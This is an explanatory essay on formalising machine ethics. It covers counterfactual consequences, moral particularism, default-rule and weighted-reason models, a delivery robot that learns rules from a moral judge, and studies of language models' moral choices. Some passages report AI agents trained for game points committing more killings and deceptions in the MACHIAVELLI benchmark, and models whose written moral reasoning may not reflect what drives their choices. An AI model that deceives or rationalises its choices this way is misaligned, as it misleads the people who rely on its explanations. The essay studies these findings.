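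1. You never went to the pub, so your going has no consequences. The theory must mean the consequences it *would* have had.
2. Suppose the world contains real chance. If you had gone, the next coin that somebody tossed might have landed heads and might have landed tails. It is therefore not true that it would have landed heads, nor that it would have landed tails.
3. Tiny changes in what people do affect which children are born, and so the rest of history. That also depends on chance, so there is no fact about how good the history after your visit to the pub would have been.
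4. Suppose instead that the laws of nature determine everything. "If you had gone to the pub" still doesn't specify the millisecond of your arrival or the state of the rest of the world, and these details could change everything that follows.

Philosophers already worried about cluelessness, the problem that nobody can know the long-term effects of an act. Hájek adds the problem of clumsiness. Suppose God told you that arriving 17 milliseconds after a certain moment would lead to a wonderful future, and arriving 18 milliseconds after it would lead to a terrible one. You could not control your arrival precisely enough to use the information.

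Some philosophers hold that there is a fact about every such counterfactual, even if nobody can discover it. Hájek replies that a prediction about a coin toss becomes true or false when the coin lands, but a toss that never happens has no such moment. If he is right, the same objection applies to measures of harm that assume a fixed fact about how a patient would have responded to another drug.

His own solution is to replace "what would happen" with expected value. If a psychopath connects a doomsday device to a fair coin, it is not true that billions of people would die as a result, since the coin might land tails. Objective consequentialism stated in terms of what would happen therefore fails to explain why the act is wrong. Expected value explains it because the act has a 0.5 chance of killing billions.

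Probabilities are also less sensitive to small details. Hájek compares the effects of an act to balls bouncing down a board of pegs. Nobody can predict where a single ball will land, but moving the release point to the left will almost certainly shift the whole pile to the left. Similarly, we can be confident that giving to Oxfam has better expected consequences than going on a killing spree.

Hal's planner already works with probabilities and doesn't require a definite answer about whether he *would* have died if he had waited. The objection doesn't apply to retrospection either, since comparing possible futures doesn't require claiming that one of them would have come about.

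Expected value calculations need probabilities but cannot supply them, and Hájek accepts that they may be so imprecise that neither act comes out better. In the small version of Hal's problem, the expected value of stealing is 3.4 higher, but the model covers only two hours. If long-term effects could change that difference by anything from −10 to +10, stealing could be anywhere from 6.6 worse to 13.4 better, and the calculation would not favor either act. If the distant effects are equally likely to be good or bad whatever Hal does, they cancel out and the difference remains 3.4. A designer who ends the model at two hours is relying on that assumption.

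## A borrowed book that turns out to be stolen: whether moral reasons can be listed in advance

Before Hal's planner can compare futures, somebody has to specify what counts morally: Hal's welfare, Carla's welfare and the ban on stealing. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy doubts that morality rests on lists like this. In one of his examples, you borrow a book from a friend, which gives you a reason to return it to her. Then you learn that she stole it from the library. Dancy thinks that having borrowed the book from her no longer gives you any reason to return it to her, not even one outweighed by a stronger reason to take it to the library.

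### Holism, particularism and virtue without a code

The general doctrine, holism about reasons, is that a feature that favours an act in one situation may count for nothing, or against it, in another. Dancy's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moral Particularism*, defends it with an example from outside ethics. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe that the thing is blue. Reasons for action can also reverse. An act's illegality usually counts against it, but can count in its favour if the point is to protest against the law it breaks. Dancy sees no ground for thinking that moral reasons work differently, especially as nobody can say with confidence which reasons are moral.

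From holism Dancy infers particularism, the view that moral thought does not depend on a supply of principles. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A moral principle identifies a feature that makes the same difference everywhere, either by settling what to do or by always counting on the same side.
2. Reasons don't have to behave like that in order to be reasons.
3. So a person can judge a case correctly by seeing what its features do there, without a principle.
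4. A few features may happen never to vary, but morality would be possible even if they did.

An obvious reply is to build the exceptions into the principle. "I promised" becomes "I promised, and the act isn't immoral", and then "and nobody forced me to promise". Dancy answers that this has no obvious stopping point, and that the result would not be a reason anyway. The absence of duress enables a promise to count as a reason for keeping it, but isn't itself a reason to keep it. The long version therefore only guarantees that one of its parts is a reason. A programmer may not mind, since a guarantee is exactly what a program needs. It is harder to explain how anyone could know that the list of exceptions was complete.

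John McDowell reached a related conclusion in 1979 by thinking about virtuous people. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), he describes a virtuous person as "one who sees situations in a certain distinctive way". He claims that nobody can turn this way of seeing into a code. However carefully people write down what virtue requires, they will find cases where they can see that applying the code mechanically would be wrong.

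This claim draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of following a rule. A pupil who has learned to add 2 writes 996, 998, 1,000, 1,004, 1,008, and insists that he is going on in the same way. The teacher can explain further, but the pupil could misunderstand the explanation too. On this view, other people continue the series correctly because they share training and a sense of what counts as "the same", which no further rule could replace. If even adding 2 depends on this shared background, written rules are unlikely to be enough for kindness.

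This is a powerful argument, but it applies wherever people use concepts, and machines still add 2 reliably. They can do so because everybody agrees on the right continuation for every number, so an engineer can check the result. People don't agree in this way about kindness, which is a bigger worry for a designer than Wittgenstein's general point. Judging without consulting principles also doesn't show that there are none, since people can often just see that a sentence is ungrammatical, although grammar has rules.

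### What holism costs a formal model

Suppose a designer describes each case by ten yes/no features, such as whether you borrowed the book and whether the lender stole it. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. An additive score, like the rescue robot's, needs only ten weights, but it makes every feature count the same in all 1,024 cases. To let features interact in pairs, the designer can use

$$S = \sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\, x_i x_j$$

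where each x is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is not. Ten features form 45 pairs, so the score now has 55 weights. If "borrowed" has a weight of +1 and the pair "borrowed and stolen" has −1, the theft cancels the reason to return the book to your friend.

A weight on a pair of features can also reverse a reason's effect. Dancy describes a boy whose pleasure in squashing worms makes the act worse. If pleasure counts +1, the worms' suffering −3, and the two together a further −2, the act scores −4 with the pleasure and −3 without it.

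But suppose your friend has since paid the library for the stolen book. Her claim to it returns, and the clean way to represent this is to add a weight for all three features together. There are 120 such triples. If the designer allows groups of every size, the score has 1,023 weights and a constant, which makes it equivalent to a table with one entry for each of the 1,024 cases.

Holism therefore doesn't rule out a formal description of morality. If the ten features are all that matter, some table of 1,024 entries gets every case right. Philosophers on both sides refuse to call a list of complete descriptions and verdicts a moral principle, because it is full of irrelevant detail and explains nothing. A robot could still use one, but filling it in is hard. MedEthEx could go from four judged cases to 18 because its designers assumed that the same few duties mattered in every case, and a thoroughgoing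 holist rejects such assumptions. Each further feature also doubles the table, and the ten may leave out one that matters, such as whether the book was stolen.

McKeever and Ridge, in *Turning on Default Reasons* (2007), object that if almost anything can be a reason in the right context, as particularism holds, the colour of someone's shoelaces seems to be on a level with pain. Dancy answers that some features are reasons by default. When pain isn't bad, something must explain why, but no such explanation is needed when it is bad. This would let a designer begin with a short list of these default reasons and add exceptions, which seems close to having principles. Crisp, in *Ethics without reasons?*, argues that a plausible particularism built on Dancy's holism will end up close to generalism, the view that morality depends on principles.

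Crisp also objects that Dancy's examples are not about ultimate reasons. In the book case, the ultimate reason might be that people should have what they have a right to. That reason favors returning the book to your friend if she owns it and to the library if she stole it, so in both cases it counts in favor of giving the book to whoever has a right to it. Dancy would reply that even reasons that seem ultimate can fail. For example, it may be considerate to wipe a torturer's brow, but his sweat gives you no reason to do so. That seems right about the torturer, but the reply is less persuasive against Crisp's own candidate for an ultimate reason, that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an act.

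### Outweighing a reason and excluding it

In *Reasons as Defaults*, the philosopher John Horty offers a logic in which reasons vary from case to case while the default rules that produce them stay fixed. A default rule supports a conclusion that holds normally but not always. For example, Tweety is a bird, so Tweety flies, unless a stronger rule about penguins applies. Some rules have priority over others, and a rule can also exclude another rule from consideration.

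The borrowed book (the formalisation here is the author's own) takes three rules:

```
d1: You borrowed the book from your friend  →  return it to your friend
d2: The library owns the book               →  return it to the library
d3: Your friend stole the book              →  exclude d1
```

Suppose d2 has priority over d1. If your friend owns the book, only d1 applies and you return it to her. If she stole it from the library and we leave out d3, d1 and d2 both apply but conflict, and d2 wins. Having borrowed the book from your friend is still a reason to return it to her, but the library's claim defeats that reason. If we include d3, d1 drops out before the comparison begins, so having borrowed the book is no reason at all to return it to her.

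You take the book to the library with or without d3. But d3 matters if the library has closed for good and nobody else has a claim to the book. Without it, nothing now defeats d1, so you should return the book to the thief, whereas with it you have no reason to. Dancy wanted this distinction between a reason that is outweighed and a consideration that is no longer a reason.

If your friend has paid the library since the theft, a fourth rule can exclude d3, so d1 applies again. Default reasoning can also set the priorities between rules, so one rule need not outrank another in every situation.

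Having borrowed the book is thus a reason to return it in some cases and not in others, as holism requires, even though every rule is general. Holism alone does not imply particularism. Kant arguably held a view of this kind, on which someone's happiness counts in favour of an act only if pursuing it is consistent with the moral law. Dancy has replied that any principles compatible with holism would be "cosmic accidents". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his opponents answer that this depends on what goodness is. If being good simply is being non-malicious pleasure, then it is no accident that pleasure counts except when it is malicious.

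Horty's logic refutes a claim of inconsistency, but it cannot show that a finite set of rules would cover every case. The program includes d3 only because Dancy thought of the theft.

### Learning how much each reason weighs

The default rules above are ranked but have no weights, so we can't tell from them when several weaker reasons together beat a stronger one. *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, 2024) uses numerical weights instead. Its model is a graph, a diagram of considerations joined by arrows. A reason points to an option and counts for or against it. Three other kinds of consideration point to a reason or to one another: an amplifier strengthens its target, an attenuator weakens it, and an undercutter reduces its weight to zero. Alcaraz and colleagues assume that each consideration has a default weight, and that amplifiers, attenuators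 or undercutters explain any departure from it in a particular case.

In their example, your mother has given you a piece of cake and made you promise to eat it. Your hungry niece, who stole a toy from another child earlier, is sitting next to you. You can eat the cake or give it to her. The reasons and their default weights are:

- for eating it, your promise (2) and your own pleasure (2);
- for giving it to her, her hunger (3) and her pleasure (2);
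- against giving it to her, the theft of the toy (3).

Eating the cake totals 4 and giving it away totals 3 + 2 − 3 = 2, so you should eat it. Then you learn that your niece sincerely regrets the theft, which is an attenuator with a weight of 2, and your mother releases you from the promise, which is an undercutter. The regret cuts the theft's weight from 3 to 1. The totals for each state of affairs are:

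| What has changed | Eat the cake | Give it to your niece | Permissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 2 | Eat |
| Your mother releases you | 2 | 2 | Either |
| Your niece regrets the theft | 4 | 4 | Either |
| Both | 2 | 4 | Give |

Neither fact is a reason to give her the cake, but together they reverse the verdict. The borrowed book case is simpler because the theft undercuts the loan as a reason to return the book to the lender.

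The case of the boy with the worms is harder to handle, because weights cannot be negative and no modifier can turn a reason for an act into a reason against it. The designer would have to enter the boy's pleasure twice, once for the act and once against it. The fact that the worms suffer would undercut the first entry, and the fact that nothing suffers would undercut the second.

To find the default weights, Alcaraz and colleagues use a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidate solutions by a process modelled on natural selection:

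1. Start with ten candidates. Each is a full list of weights between 0 and 5, all set at first to 2.5.
2. Score each candidate by how many training cases it gets right, meaning that it permits exactly the options that the known answer permits.
3. Keep the better candidates, and replace 40 per cent of the set with new ones that combine the first part of one list with the second part of another.
4. Change one randomly chosen weight to a random value.
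5. Repeat from step 2, for up to 100 rounds.

In the experiments, a computer rather than a person judged the cases. It generated a large random graph with five options, drew 500 smaller graphs from it, and used weights hidden from the algorithm to work out the right answer for each. Alcaraz and colleagues gave the algorithm 200 of these cases with their answers and tested it on the other 300.

It got about 90 per cent of the new cases right with 50 considerations, and well over 80 per cent with 100. They also tried four formulas for how modifiers change a weight. Each of the four scored between 90 and 96 per cent, whichever formula had produced the answers. Accuracy barely changed when up to 40 per cent of the training cases could have random answers instead of the correct ones.

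That last result seemed too good, so Alcaraz and colleagues tried giving every consideration the same weight, with no learning. This was right in 62 per cent of cases under the formula that adds and subtracts, and in 69 to 73 per cent under the other three. Much of the accuracy therefore comes from the arrows, which the algorithm receives ready-made. By the researchers' own figures, learning the weights adds another 22 to 28 percentage points. They credit good weights with 30 to 40, but that is the gap between the equal-weight results and a perfect score.

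The experiments show that the method recovers weights efficiently when the graph is right. They don't test particularism. The same graph generates both the questions and the answers, so no case can depend on a consideration that the graph omits. Alcaraz and colleagues say that the framework is not ready for real use and suggest that professional ethicists could supply the structure, a task that Dancy thinks nobody can finish.

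Tolerance of random errors can even be a drawback here. Suppose one loan in a hundred involves a stolen book, and the graph has no entry for theft. The algorithm will settle on weights that favour returning the book to the lender, which is right in 99 cases, and treat the exception as noise. GenEth, the Andersons' program, would flag the exception as a contradiction. Alcaraz and colleagues count it as an advantage that their method, unlike GenEth's, works on inconsistent data, but an inconsistency can be the only sign that a consideration is missing.

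### A delivery robot and its moral judge

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, using a numerical reward for doing well. A designer could include moral considerations in the reward, but Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, points out that this fits most naturally with consequentialism. Her alternative keeps the moral reasons in a separate module built on Horty's default rules.

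A robot has to carry a package over a narrow bridge. If it bumps into people on the bridge, they may fall into the river, and anyone in the water will drown unless the robot rescues them. The parts work together as follows:

1. The robot registers the morally relevant facts, such as "there is a person in the water".
2. A reasoning unit applies its rules. A person in the water is a reason to attempt a rescue, and a person on the bridge is a reason not to push. If the robot cannot meet both obligations, a priority order decides between them.
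3. Specialised components make the robot comply. For a prohibition, a "shield" can block any movement that would violate it. For a task such as a rescue, the robot can use a neural network trained for that purpose.
4. If no obligation requires otherwise, the robot gets on with its delivery.
5. A moral judge, such as a group of people affected by the robot, comments on what it did, and the reasoning unit updates its rules.

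At first the robot may have no rule about drowning and drive past someone in the river. The judge tells it that it had a reason to rescue that person, and the robot adds the rule. It can learn priorities in the same way. Because the rules are separate from the skills, the robot can add a rule about rescues without relearning how to deliver packages. People can also inspect the rule behind an action, which matters to Dargasz because she wants agents that act for the right reasons.

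Dargasz reports that a prototype learned its rules from feedback and acted on them, and that the tests also exposed limitations. But the judge that gave the feedback was itself a rule-based program. The experiment shows that a robot can learn rules from verdicts on cases when someone has already written the rules that produce them. McDowell's claim is about judges whose verdicts no such program could reproduce.

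Her example of a priority shows what he means. A robot that ranks rescue above not pushing may push someone off the bridge to reach a drowning person, and Dargasz thinks this is arguably sound. Perhaps it is if the person on the bridge can be pulled out of the water afterwards, but it is much less plausible if there are three people on the bridge and time to rescue only one. A fixed ranking of the two rules gives the same answer in both cases. Horty's logic allows a further rule that changes the ranking, but the judge would first have to see a case that calls for it.

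### Would a new exception make a difference?

In all these systems, somebody has to notice an exception before it affects a verdict. The programmer writes d3, the ethicist draws an arrow, or the judge objects after the robot has driven past. A defender can say that people learn in much the same way. Dancy agrees that experience teaches people what to look out for, but he thinks it does so by showing them the sort of difference a feature *can* make, so they can recognise new differences in unfamiliar situations. A system that only records exceptions would lack this ability.

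One could test for it by dividing the judged cases by the kind of exception they contain, instead of at random. Suppose people give verdicts on several hundred loans. The designers train the system on ordinary loans, stolen goods, and goods that the lender has since sold to someone else, and hold back every case in which returning the thing would be dangerous. The classic example is in Plato's *Republic*, where a friend lends you weapons, goes mad, and asks for them back. The system can represent the friend's madness, but madness made no difference to the verdict in any case it trained on.

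With only the rules about loans, ownership and theft, Horty's logic implies that you should return the weapons. A graph with no arrow leading from the friend's madness gives the same result. A system with the ability Dancy describes would refuse to return them. To pass the test, it should also ignore changes that don't matter, such as the colour of the friend's shoelaces. Without this requirement, a machine that refused whenever it met anything unfamiliar would do well.

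A generalist might also pass this test by relying on a few underlying reasons. "People should have what they have a right to" covers both the stolen book and the sold one with one entry. It gives the wrong answer for the weapons, which still belong to the friend, but "don't help people to hurt others" covers those, along with poison and car keys. The designers could therefore keep adding batches of new cases and count how many entries the system needs to get them right. If the count levels off, that is evidence that a finite list is enough, at least for loans. If it keeps rising with every batch, McDowell's claim looks much stronger.

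McKeever and Ridge expect it to level off. They argue that people could judge new cases reliably only if those cases rested on a finite number of considerations, each with a finite number of things that enable or defeat it. Some of their critics reply that human moral skill is more limited than this assumes, and can fail in entirely new situations. The test would therefore need a second group of people, who had seen only the training cases, to judge the held-back ones. If they disagreed about the weapons as often as the machine got them wrong, the machine's errors would be poor evidence that human judgement contains something no list can capture.

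## A language model in a text adventure: moral choices without a written tree

Hal's planner, GenEth and Horty's logic all work from moral considerations that people supply. The language models behind most current AI systems don't need people to list these considerations. A language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Given a situation and some options, it assigns a probability to each possible reply, and a random draw based on those probabilities usually picks one. A user can describe the stolen book in ordinary English, even if theft wasn't planned for in advance. But nobody can look up a rule or weight that records how much the theft counted.

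### A game with moral labels

MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Alexander Pan and colleagues published in 2023, tests such systems in text adventures. Each scene describes a situation and offers several options, and the player's choice leads to the next scene. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports 134 games with more than 572,000 scenes. Each game branches like a choice tree, but the player doesn't have to work backward from the outcomes or represent the tree at all.

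Labels record the points each option earns, the power it gives the player, and any loss of well-being it causes other characters. They also mark thirteen kinds of ethical violation, including killing, deception and stealing. These labels are as coarse as the endpoints of a small decision tree, since "stealing" would cover both Hal's theft of insulin and an ordinary burglary.

Mujtaba and colleagues compare several players on ten of the games. Violations are relative to a player that chooses at random, which scores 100.

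| Player | Points | Killing | All violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained to earn points | 29.7 | 162 | 162 |
| Trained to earn points, with a penalty for harm | 27.7 | 102 | 106 |
| Language model | 12.8 | 81 | 104 |
| Language model with an instruction to be ethical | 12.4 | 77 | 97 |

A player trained only to earn points commits many more violations than a random one, and the penalty removes most of the difference while lowering the score only slightly. The language model was Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. It earned hardly more points than the random player, so its modest number of violations may be due more to weak play than to restraint, and is little evidence of how current models would behave.

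### The bear, the lion and option 2

An investigator may want to know what a language model that made a choice in one scene would have done in another. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a player who meets a bear in the woods and can face it (option 1), hide (option 2) or run away (option 3). The model picks option 2. The counterfactual question is what it would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the lion and the other two options are cautious.

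Earlier methods apply Pearl's three steps to the tokens. They treat the model as adding a random number to each token's score and picking the token with the highest total. Abduction infers which random numbers could have led the model to pick "2". The investigator then replaces the bear scene with the lion scene and adds the same random numbers to the new scores. The number for "2" was probably high, so "2" becomes more likely in the lion scene too. Hiding from a bear then counts as evidence that the player would confront a lion, because both actions are labeled "2".

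Pona and colleagues add a variable for what the action means, which they call an abstraction. Here it has two values, cautious and courageous. The three steps become:

1. Infer the random element from the fact that the player was cautious, ignoring the token "2".
2. Use it to work out how likely the player is to be cautious in the lion scene.
3. Divide that probability among the cautious options in proportion to how likely the model was to pick each, and do the same for the courageous ones.

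Some invented probabilities show the size of the effect:

| Option | Bear scene | Lion scene |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Face the bear, 0.2 | Cautious, 0.3 |
| 2 | Hide, 0.5 | Face the lion, 0.4 |
| 3 | Run away, 0.3 | Cautious, 0.3 |

The model gives the cautious choice a probability of 0.8 in the bear scene and 0.6 in the lion scene. We can treat the random element as a number between 0 and 1 that produces caution above 0.2 with the bear and above 0.4 with the lion. Because the player was cautious with the bear, the number is above 0.2, and the chance that it is also above 0.4 is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The probability that the player faces the lion instead of choosing caution therefore falls from 0.4 to 0.25. The token method would raise that probability to 0.8.

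In MACHIAVELLI, Pona and colleagues use the moral labels as abstractions. In one scene the player, a small model called OLMo-1B, picks an option that causes physical harm. Their method then raises the probability of every harmful option in a second scene, while the token method raises whichever option has the same number. The second scene also has an extra option, for which the token method has no random number to carry over. (Read literally, the paper's equations would change nothing in these games, because a fixed label has no randomness of its own to infer. The examples make sense if the random element covers the whole step from scene to meaning, as in the calculation above.)

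The games are only illustrations, and the measurements come from two writing tasks. In the first, the researchers altered a model's internal state so that it wrote about women instead of men, and checked 250 biographies for unwanted changes of profession. The most likely profession changed in 4 per cent of cases with the abstract method and 40 per cent with the token method. In the second, they changed a word in the opening of a Reddit comment. The most likely emotion changed in 2 to 5 per cent of cases with the abstract method and 32 to 37 per cent with the token method.

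These differences are large, but the method uses the profession to generate the new biography, so the profession unsurprisingly usually stays the same. When another language model generated the categories, the abstract method still did better, but the emotion category changed in 27 to 41 per cent of cases.

If a program draws its tokens by adding random numbers to scores, the token method correctly describes what that program would have printed with the same random numbers. The abstract method comes closer to describing how a player with the same tendency would behave, which is usually what matters for judging the player. Its result depends on which tendency the investigator names, and the label "cautious" would also cover a player who hid to ambush the bear.

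### Explanations and choices

The investigator could ask the model why it hid, but the answer would be more text generated by the same model. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that written reasoning often rationalises a choice after the fact.

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 13 models. They used six dilemmas, including the trolley problem and a case about stolen food. They gave each model every dilemma as a direct question, with a request to reason step by step, and with a request to answer as a moral philosopher. They collected three responses to each version, for a total of more than 600. Other language models then sorted the responses by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. Reasoning at stages 1 and 2 appeals to punishment and self-interest,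 at stages 3 and 4 to social expectations and rules, and at stages 5 and 6 to abstract principles.

| Stage | Model responses | Typical human figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | about 5% |
| 2 | 1% | about 10% |
| 3 | 3% | about 15% |
| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | 31% | about 5% |

The average stage hardly varied between dilemmas (5.28 to 5.61) or between models (5.00 to 6.00). Kasat and colleagues suggest that training taught the models the language of mature moral reasoning but not the reasoning itself, a pattern they call "moral ventriloquism". They acknowledge that their data cannot prove this.

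High stages are weak evidence for it, because a human ethicist might also appeal to principles in all six dilemmas. Kasat and colleagues recognise that Kohlberg's top stages resemble what developers train models to produce. As a partial control, they offer a model tuned for programming, which they say had less moral training and scored lower. But in their figures that model, Qwen3-30B Coder, averaged 5.33, higher than the general-purpose Qwen3-32B at 5.00.

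The comparison of reasons with choices is more relevant. Across all models, the two were strongly associated (Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.61). But in some models, high-stage reasons often accompanied choices that the researchers considered more typical of stage 3 or 4. The gap was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B. Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and a person can defend stealing a drug, or refusing to steal it, at any stage, so this gap does not show a serious inconsistency.

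*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) varies the facts more systematically. In each case, someone witnesses a crime committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The crime is fraud, burglary or assault, at four levels of severity. Six models answered three questions about each case: whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and "Do you report it?" Variations in wording brought the total to 1,296 prompts.

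The models favoured reporting the culprit in more than 90 per cent of cases, both when asked what is right and when asked what they would do. They predicted that people would report only about half the time, and less often when the culprit had a close relationship with the witness. In one case, the witness's best friend commits a serious burglary. o3-mini answered that reporting him is right because personal relationships shouldn't outweigh the responsibility to act, but that people would stay silent out of loyalty.

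Calling an action right is consistent with predicting that people often won't do it, though the study calls this gap an inconsistency. It would be more worrying if a model's own decisions differed from its judgements of what is right. The six main models showed little of this, but in a further test one version of the OLMo model endorsed reporting in 84 per cent of cases, chose it in 53 per cent and predicted it in 11 per cent.

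The study also does not establish that the predictions are accurate. Four people judged 80 of the cases, and their answers correlated well with the models' predictions, but they were asked whether each crime *should* be reported. The evidence about loyalty also has a weakness. It comes partly from counting words, and the list of loyalty words includes "family", so an explanation that merely repeats that the culprit is a family member counts as appealing to loyalty. A second method that did not count words gave similar patterns.

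Both studies compare text with text, since "Yes, I report it" only describes conduct. Testing whether a stated reason drives a choice requires changing the fact it cites and seeing whether the choice changes. If a model's explanations treat friendship as irrelevant, but the model reports friends less often than strangers for the same crime, the explanations leave out something that affects its choices. Researchers can also examine a model's internal workings, but *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) concludes that current techniques cannot confirm that a verdict rests on morally relevant considerations.

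### The right act for the right reasons

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser think that reasons matter even if every choice is correct. Their 2015 argument concerns autonomous weapons that select their own targets. As Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, restates it, they grant that such weapons might one day make moral decisions as good as a human's, but hold that deploying them would still be wrong. The argument goes roughly like this:

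1. It matters morally why someone kills. There is something wrong with sending a soldier who kills only legitimate targets but does so out of racial hatred.
2. To act for a reason, an agent must take something to be a reason, which requires an attitude such as a belief or a desire.
3. Machines have no such attitudes.
4. So a machine cannot kill for the right reasons, however well it selects its targets.

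Purves, Jenkins and Strawser allow that other considerations, such as far fewer mistakes, could outweigh this objection. Simpson considers the argument unsound. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) replies that real soldiers are likely, but not certain, to act for the right reasons, and that a weapon that cannot act for the wrong ones is preferable. That reply is less reassuring when the system learned from human writing. Its choice of target might depend on ethnicity, and the same people would be victims whether or not this counts as acting for a reason.

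The hateful soldier is objectionable partly because he is unreliable. He chooses correctly while every member of the group he hates is a legitimate target, but he may also shoot one who surrenders. Tests can check how a machine responds to a surrender. If it always responds correctly, the remaining complaint is that nobody killed the target for a good reason. Scanlon denies that intentions affect whether an act is permissible, so he would presumably not forbid the act on that ground. For Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, the complaint remains however well the machine does on tests of its conduct.

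Dargasz proposes a different standard, under which an action is justifiable if it follows from a sound set of reasons with plausible priorities. If her delivery robot ranks "don't push people off the bridge" above rescuing someone who is drowning, an observer can find that ranking and correct it. This standard would not satisfy someone who accepts step 2, since a stored rule is not a belief. But the robot's rules help select its actions, so reading them shows part of why it acted, which a language model's explanation is not guaranteed to do.

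### What an outsider can check

The difference is clearest in a comparison with Bendel's kind of rule tree:

| | Rule tree | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| What can affect the choice | The questions in the tree | Possibly anything in the description |
| Why it made this choice | The path it followed | An explanation that may omit the real cause |
| What it does in other cases | 20 yes/no questions give 21 paths to read | Someone has to try them |
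| A consideration nobody listed | Has no effect | May have an effect |
| Correcting a mistake | Change a question | Retrain or re-instruct the model, then test again |

To be 95 per cent confident that a model commits violations in fewer than one scene in a thousand, a tester needs to run about 3,000 scenes with no violations. Even then, the result applies only to scenes like those tested.

The tree's advantage is smaller than the table suggests, however, because a person or another program has to answer its questions. In a car, image-recognition software answers "Is it a human?", and it can be as hard to inspect as a language model. The tree also has no way to detect that a relevant fact is missing. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on this ability and on identifying relevant features, weighing them, connecting them to moral reasons and reaching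 a coherent judgement. None of the double-effect programs contains the question of whether the man on the footbridge had agreed to be pushed, but a language model might generate it.

Designers can also put an explicit check on a player they cannot inspect. Mujtaba and colleagues train a separate classifier for each kind of violation and mix its preferences with the player's own:

$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{player}}(a) + \alpha\,P_{\text{label}}(a)$$

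Here π(a) is the final probability of action a, and α sets the classifier's influence. When α is 1, the player has no influence. The player here is the one trained for points, but the method would work with any player that gives each option a probability. An outsider can see which violations the designer chose to discourage and how strongly. With α at 0.5, though, points fall from 29.7 to 15.6 and violations only return to the random player's level, which is a worse trade-off than the penalty during training achieves.

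Mixing probabilities also cannot enforce a prohibition. If the player gives a killing a probability of 0.9 and the classifier gives it 0.02, the result at α = 0.5 is still 0.46. A shield like the one in Dargasz's robot could block any action that a classifier flags, but these classifiers detect only about 90 per cent of the violations they are trained to find.
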